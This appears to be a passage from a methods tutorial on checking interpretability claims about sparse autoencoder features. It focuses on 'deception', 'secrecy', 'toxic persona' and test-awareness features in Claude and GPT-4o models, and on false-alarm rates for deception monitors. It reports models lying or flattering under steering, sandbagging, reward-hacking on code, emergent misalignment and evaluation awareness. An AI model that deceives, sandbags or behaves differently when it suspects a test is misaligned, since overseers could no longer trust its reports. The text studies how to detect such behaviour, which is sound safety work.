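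According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a feature is necessary on some distribution of inputs, while steering suggests that it is sufficient in some context. A feature can be sufficient without being necessary if the model has a good substitute for it.

Ablation can also fail because an autoencoder feature may match a concept's direction but be inactive when the concept is present, so removing it changes nothing. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained autoencoders on a small artificial model whose true concepts were known. Bal counted a concept as recovered if some feature's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. Two of the 22 recovered concepts in a well-trained autoencoder had a matching feature that was never active when the concept was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a badly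 trained one.

Some of these failures arose because the model had stored two concepts in opposite directions along one line. The feature was active for one concept and off for the other, so ablating it had exactly zero effect on the second. Steering along the same line, however, changed the second concept strongly and specifically. Bal found the same kind of inactive match in a published autoencoder for GPT-2, but only for one of seven recovered concepts.

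A causal effect may also be narrower than the feature's name suggests. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, ablating one French feature in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's French output but left its comprehension of French intact. "This feature affects whether the model writes French" is a better description than "this feature contains the model's knowledge of French".

Before explaining a null ablation result by redundancy, a researcher should check whether the test could have detected an effect. Suppose removing feature 4,217 changes the model's loss by an average of zero over 100 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.10, so if a change of 0.05 would matter, the result is inconclusive. With 1,600 prompts and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval narrows to about ±0.025, which rules out an average change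 of 0.05 on such prompts.

If removing one feature really does have a negligible effect, the researcher can test whether redundancy is the reason. If it is, removing the feature together with its substitutes should have a larger effect than removing an equally large group of matched controls. But 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs, and a search through them for combinations with a large effect would find some by chance. The researcher should therefore choose the group before seeing any ablation results, for example by taking the features whose directions are most similar to that of feature 4,217.

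## Checking claims about safety-relevant features

Several AI developers now search their models for features that track deception, malice or awareness of being tested, and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Labels for these features are easier to get wrong than most. Mislabeling a feature for French does little harm, but a wrong label on a "deception feature" can lead an auditor to trust a deceptive model or distrust an honest one.

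### Why selection matters more here

Labelled examples of a model deceiving someone on its own initiative are rare, so researchers often study instructed lies instead. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compares feature activations under truthful and deceptive instructions, selects the two features in each layer that differ most, and describes a small set of such features as "deception-associated". Some of these features are active almost exclusively under one type of instruction, which luck can't explain. But a feature that responds to the instruction itself, rather than to deception, would behave in the same way. Telling the two apart would require examples of the model lying without being instructed to.

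The largest autoencoder in Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), *Scaling Monosemanticity*, has about 12 million features that ever activate. If a language model labeled these features and wrongly mentioned deception in one of every 10,000 labels, it would produce about 1,200 false "deception features".

Some automatic labels have strong connotations. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* mentions a feature of Llama 3.3 70B labelled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage". That sounds like sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), but the label would also fit an exaggerated job application. The post sensibly asks whether such features work better than random ones, because earlier work showed that adding noise to a model can restore abilities it was told to hide.

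A feature can also stay inactive when the behavior named in its label occurs. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), models lied in a game while features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive in most of the examples. Only a feature labeled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. This is good evidence against relying on the labels, but weaker evidence that the secrecy feature tracks lying. That feature stood out only after the experimenters had looked at several, and it may respond to the subject of the game instead. The right comparison would be its activity on honest turns from the same game.

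Auditors are also under pressure to find something, which can influence which features they keep. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) takes the 200 features per subject area that increased most in misaligned models. The researchers then choose among them by hand, giving priority to those whose explanations mention jailbreaks, harm, deception or mockery. Their comparison is a good control for changes that come merely from training on a subject. But because they favoured features with these explanations, their final list can't show that misalignment works mainly through such features.

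### Deception and sycophancy features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. About 15 million of these features were live, meaning they were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. To find a feature for a topic, the team usually looked for features that were active on a handful of prompts about the topic and inactive on contrasting prompts.

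A few prompts can rule out many candidate features, but not always enough of them. Suppose 12,000 features are unrelated to the topic and each is active on a random tenth of all prompts. If a feature passes when it is active on all three prompts about the topic and inactive on all three contrasting ones, about nine of these features would pass by chance (12,000 × 0.1³ × 0.9³). With five prompts of each kind, the expected number falls below 0.1.

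The larger problem is that a label may not match what its feature represents. One feature is labeled "treacherous turns", which in AI safety usually refers to an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel. The texts shown for it include one about a company that adds advertising once it dominates a market and one about a prosecutor who breaks a promise. "Going back on a promise" would describe them just as well. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post by an outside researcher, similarly criticizes the label of the paper's most famous feature, the Golden Gate Bridge. By the paper's own ratings, the typical text that activates this feature is irrelevant to the bridge, and the post estimates by eye that the label fits fewer than 10% of its activations. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that strong activations have the most effect on the model, so the label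 may still describe the feature's main influence on the output.

The best evidence for these claims comes from steering. With the secrecy feature fixed at five times its maximum activation, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. With the sycophantic praise feature fixed at the same multiple, it lavished praise on someone who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". A general disturbance to the model would not explain why each feature produced behaviour that matched its label. But the experiments show only what the features can do at five times their maximum activation, which may differ from what they do in ordinary use.

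A third example comes closer to detecting deception. When asked to "forget" a word, Claude would falsely claim that it had. The team noticed that a feature for internal conflict was active just before the reply. Raising this feature to twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word and admit that it couldn't forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. The team used the same prompt to find the conflict feature and to test it, so the result needs repeating on other kinds of false claims.

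Templeton and colleagues cautioned that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", and they distinguished knowing about lies from telling them. They also compared some features with simple probes built from the same few prompts. In most cases the probes failed to steer the model as expected, even where the features succeeded.

### The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o

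Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied why training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or wrong advice about cars, can make it malicious in general. They work at OpenAI and used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features. The search had several steps:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on nine sets of bad answers and measured how much each feature's average activation rose on 44 test prompts.
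2. They took the 1,000 features with the largest rises and steered the original model with each one at a fixed strength.
3. They kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers and tried each at 15 strengths. For each feature they chose the highest strength at which at most 10% of answers were incoherent.
4. They selected the ten features with the strongest effects and interpreted them by reading the texts that activated them most.

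The tenth feature in the first ranking had the strongest steering effect. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and was named "toxic persona".

The ranking and the steering used the same 44 prompts, so the steering results may be inflated by the winner's curse. Suppose steering with each of the 1,000 features had a true misalignment rate of 5%, and each feature got one answer per prompt. The highest-scoring feature would produce about 8 misaligned answers out of 44, or 18%, by chance. More answers per prompt would reduce this inflation. The paper reports no steering control with random features.

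Several other results make chance an unlikely explanation. Steering away from the feature reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Models trained on correct advice did not show the same rise in its activation. When the team repeated the first ranking on the fine-tuning data instead of the test prompts, the feature ranked 58th out of 2.1 million. A feature chosen at random would reach the top 100 about once in 21,000 tries. The feature also became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, although that model scored 0% on the main test of misalignment.

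The clearest test on new data used jailbreak prompts (prompts that try to make a model drop its safeguards) collected from the internet. The feature separated jailbreak prompts that assign the model a transgressive persona from ordinary instructions with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreak prompts with an AUC of 0.93. The second figure is more useful because it shows that the feature is somewhat specific to personas.

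Prompt length could explain part of the 0.96. The test used each prompt's peak activation, and longer prompts have more chances of a high peak. Suppose a feature's activation is random noise on every token. If a jailbreak has 400 tokens and an ordinary instruction has 20, the highest of the 420 activations is equally likely to fall on any token, so the jailbreak has the higher peak 95% of the time, giving an AUC of 0.95 from length alone. The effect is weaker for real features, which are zero on most tokens. Length probably explains less of the 0.93, because other jailbreaks also tend to be long. Wang and colleagues do not report matching the prompts for length. The running example also takes the maximum over tokens, so it needs the same check.

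The table compares these features. The last row uses the four meanings of "encodes": association, specificity, learning in training, and use by the model.

| | Secrecy and sycophantic praise | Internal conflict | Toxic persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
| Units searched | About 15 million live features in three autoencoders | The same | 2.1 million |
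| Selection rule | Usually, activity on a few prompts about the topic | Activity just before a false reply | Largest rise after fine-tuning, then strongest steering effect |
| When the label was assigned | After reading top examples | After reading top examples | After selection |
| Baseline | Probes from the same prompts, for some features | Default reply without steering | Models trained on correct advice; random-feature steering not reported |
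| Fresh-data test | Steering on prompts not used for the label | Not reported | New jailbreak prompts; a model trained to cheat |
| Effect size | Example replies, not rates | One example | AUC of 0.96 and 0.93; steering effects in graphs |
| Meaning reached | Association; use only under strong steering | Use on one prompt | Association and use; some specificity |

None of these results compares the feature with its counterpart in an untrained network. Comparing the toxic persona feature before and after fine-tuning shows that fine-tuning increased its activation, but this is a narrower claim about learning.

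The feature also doesn't account for every kind of misalignment. Models fine-tuned on some human-written data gave a few misaligned answers without much activity in this feature. Wang and colleagues attribute those answers to a different effect that also makes models incoherent. A monitor based on this feature alone would probably miss such answers.

### Test awareness in recent system cards

The newest claims are mostly about whether a model recognises that it is being tested. They involve groups of features or a mix of tools, so they don't fit the table above.

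Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model's internal recognition of tests became more prominent during training. *Tim Hua's Shortform* says the features that became more active included one for "AI safety". Anthropic checked whether such features could predict the model's behaviour in honeypots, which are invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. The features predicted better than chance whether the model would mention being tested, and whether it would behave well even when it did not mention this. Both effects were weak, and weaker still when the features were measured on the prompt alone.

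The prompt-only result is the better evidence, because the model's own words can't influence the score. Anthropic treats it as some evidence that the features help cause the model to mention tests. But some invented situations are more obviously artificial than others, and an artificial prompt could both activate the features and lead the model to mention tests through some other mechanism, producing the same correlation. The prediction test establishes only an association, so evidence that the model uses the features has to come from steering. Anthropic says plainly that the effect is weak. It also points out that recognising a test might just remind the model of its principles, so the finding doesn't imply strategic deception.

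By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting test awareness as a single percentage. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method used for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of a behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

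That definition includes a claim about use, but cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The percentage also depends on how often the investigator and judge see a connection that isn't there. If the pipeline catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others, a measured 43% means a true share of about 41%. If it wrongly flags 30% of the others, the true share is only 22%:

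true share = (0.43 − false alarm rate) / (0.90 − false alarm rate).

One way to estimate the false alarm rate is to give the investigator internal readings from a different transcript, without saying so, and count how often the score still reaches 6. A seven-point difference between two models would be hard to interpret if their false alarm rates differed.

Anthropic uses strong mental vocabulary elsewhere in these documents. In June 2026, it wrote that its interpretability analyses indicate that Claude Mythos 5 "is aware that these actions are transgressive" when it takes reckless steps for a user. Before accepting that wording, a reader would want to know whether the same signals appear when the model only reads about someone else breaking a rule. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises a similar concern about the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.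 Anthropic had used both emotion vectors and autoencoder features but did not report them together for the episodes most relevant to safety. Peiris argues that two hypotheses fit the published results and that reporting both measures for the same episodes could help decide between them.

### Screening leniently and confirming strictly

Wrongly identifying a feature as encoding deception wastes effort and can give false reassurance. If the feature actually responds to fiction about liars, it will stay inactive while the model lies about its work. But a correction strict enough to exclude every false feature can also exclude a real one, and auditors rarely return to a feature that failed the first test. They should therefore try not to miss real features in the first stage of a search, and screen out false ones in the last.

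Suppose the concept in the running example is deception, and 20 of the 16,384 features track it weakly, each with a true AUC of 0.65. The rest are independent noise. The researcher screens all the features on 200 transcripts, half of them deceptive, then retests the features that pass, using 200 new transcripts and a Bonferroni correction for the number of features retested. The table compares a strict screen with two that control the false discovery rate (FDR).

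| Screening rule | Real features kept | Noise features kept | Real features confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni at 5% | 4 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 |
| FDR of 20% | 11 | 3 | 9 |
| FDR of 50% | 14 | 14 | 11 |

With the most lenient screen, half of the listed features are noise, but the chance that any noise feature passes the second test is still at most 5%. The researcher ends up with about three times as many real features as with the strict screen.

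Pooling all 400 transcripts under one Bonferroni correction would find about 15 of the 20, more than the two-stage approach, as in the earlier comparison with splitting. Two stages are still worthwhile when the second involves work that nobody can do for all 16,384 features, such as collecting realistic transcripts, reading weak activations, or running ablations with matched controls.

An auditor can investigate any of the 28 screened features, but should call one a deception feature only if it has been confirmed and also passes specificity tests.

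### Why most alarms are false

A feature can pass all these tests and still work poorly as an alarm, because precision falls when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a feature flags 90% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones, and one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million transcripts, it flags 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged transcripts are deceptive.

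A threshold tuned on balanced data makes this worse. Tuning for accuracy gives equal weight to a miss and a false alarm, which is reasonable when there are as many honest transcripts as deceptive ones, but in use the honest ones outnumber the deceptive ones 9,999 to 1. The table shows the same feature at three thresholds, assuming its activations are normally distributed with equal spread in the two groups.

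| Threshold | Deceptive transcripts caught, out of 100 | False alarms per million transcripts | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on balanced data | 96 | 35,600 | 0.3% |
| 1% false alarms | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Half of alarms right | 36 | 36 | 50% |

This feature has an AUC of 0.995, so a better score on balanced data would have given little warning. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* describes the same trade-off for a proposal to shut a model down when its "code error" feature is active. A low threshold would cause too many shutdowns, and a high one would miss real errors.

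Setting the third threshold also requires far more data than most studies collect. The threshold allows one false alarm in about 28,000 honest transcripts, a rate too low to measure with only 100 of them. Even if none of the 100 triggers an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 28,000 would take about 83,000 honest transcripts with no false alarms.

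A second check can help. Running an independent test with the same error rates on every alarm leaves 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so 45% of the remaining alarms are correct. But a second feature from the same autoencoder may well fire wrongly on the same stories about liars, which would make the improvement much smaller.

The base rate depends on what the alarm is meant to detect. Wang and colleagues propose using the toxic persona feature to find misaligned models rather than individual deceptive messages. They can average its activation over many prompts, and one suspect training run in 20 is easier to find than one bad transcript in 10,000. In their mixtures of good and bad training data, the feature's activation rose when only 5% of the data was bad, a level at which their misalignment test detected nothing. That makes it a promising early warning, although they would need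 to know how often it rises after harmless training.

### What a failed search shows

If an auditor searches for a deception feature and finds none, the model may still represent deception, because the autoencoder may simply lack a feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest autoencoder. They also found that a concept usually needs to be common in the training text to get a feature of its own. If a concept appears once in a billion tokens, they would expect to need about a billion live features to find one dedicated to it.

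The feature may also exist but fail the test. The next table gives the chance that a real feature passes after a Bonferroni correction for 16,384 features, when the auditor has thousands of honest transcripts but few deceptive ones. It assumes roughly normal activations.

| Deceptive transcripts | True AUC of 0.70 | True AUC of 0.80 | True AUC of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2% | 23% | 89% |
| 25 | 16% | 87% | nearly 100% |
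| 50 | 70% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With 12 transcripts, the auditor would miss a feature with a true AUC of 0.80 more than three times out of four. Searching 12 million live features instead of 16,384 raises the AUC cutoff from about 0.85 to 0.91, and the chance of finding that feature falls to about 4%. Larger dictionaries are more likely to contain the right feature, but they make that feature harder to identify from a few examples.

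The two reasons for failure combine. The 60% for London boroughs can serve as a rough guess at the chance that the autoencoder has a deception feature if the model represents deception. With 12 transcripts and a true AUC of 0.80, a search of a model that does represent deception would then succeed only 14% of the time (0.60 × 0.23). If an auditor initially put the chance that the model represents deception at 50%, finding nothing should lower it to 46%. With 50 transcripts, the search would succeed about 60% of the time, and finding nothing would lower the auditor's estimate from 50% to 29%. More transcripts could not lower it much further, because the autoencoder might still lack the feature.

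The model may also carry the information without having a single feature for it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares deception detectors trained on a layer of Gemma 2 27B with detectors trained on autoencoder features from the same model. The feature-based detectors usually scored the same or slightly lower, except in some tests where the model was under pressure to cause harm. A probe on the whole layer is therefore a useful check when a search for a feature fails.

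A dispute about *Scaling Monosemanticity* shows how easily people read too much into a failed search. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* took 22 safety features from the smallest autoencoder, looked for counterparts in the 34-million-feature one, and found only seven. The post concludes that autoencoders don't find a consistent set of features. A commenter replied that Anthropic's list of safety features was probably not exhaustive, and gave an 80% chance that searching the full autoencoder would turn up some of the missing 15. Neither writer could check this because they didn't have access to the autoencoder.

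A failed search can support a limited claim, such as "no feature in this autoencoder has an AUC of 0.90 or more for these 50 deceptive transcripts". The auditor can check that the method works by running it on a model trained to have a known fault. Wang and colleagues' misaligned models would be suitable, though the researchers note that their case was unusually easy. The behaviour was already known, a language model could detect it reliably, and the two models they compared differed only by a brief round of training.

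### A checklist for reviewers

1. How many features, autoencoders, prompts and steering strengths did the researchers try, including those they dropped?
2. Are the examples real instances of the behaviour, or instructions, role-play and stories about it?
3. When did the researchers choose the label, and does it still fit the feature's weaker activations?
4. Did the feature pass on new transcripts that match the comparison set in length and topic?
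5. Did random or matched features go through the same search and the same steering?
6. Does the evidence show association, specificity, learning or use, and does the wording claim more than that?
7. How many alarms would be right at the rate of the behaviour expected in use?
8. If the search found nothing, how strong a feature could it have missed, and did it find one in a model with a known fault?
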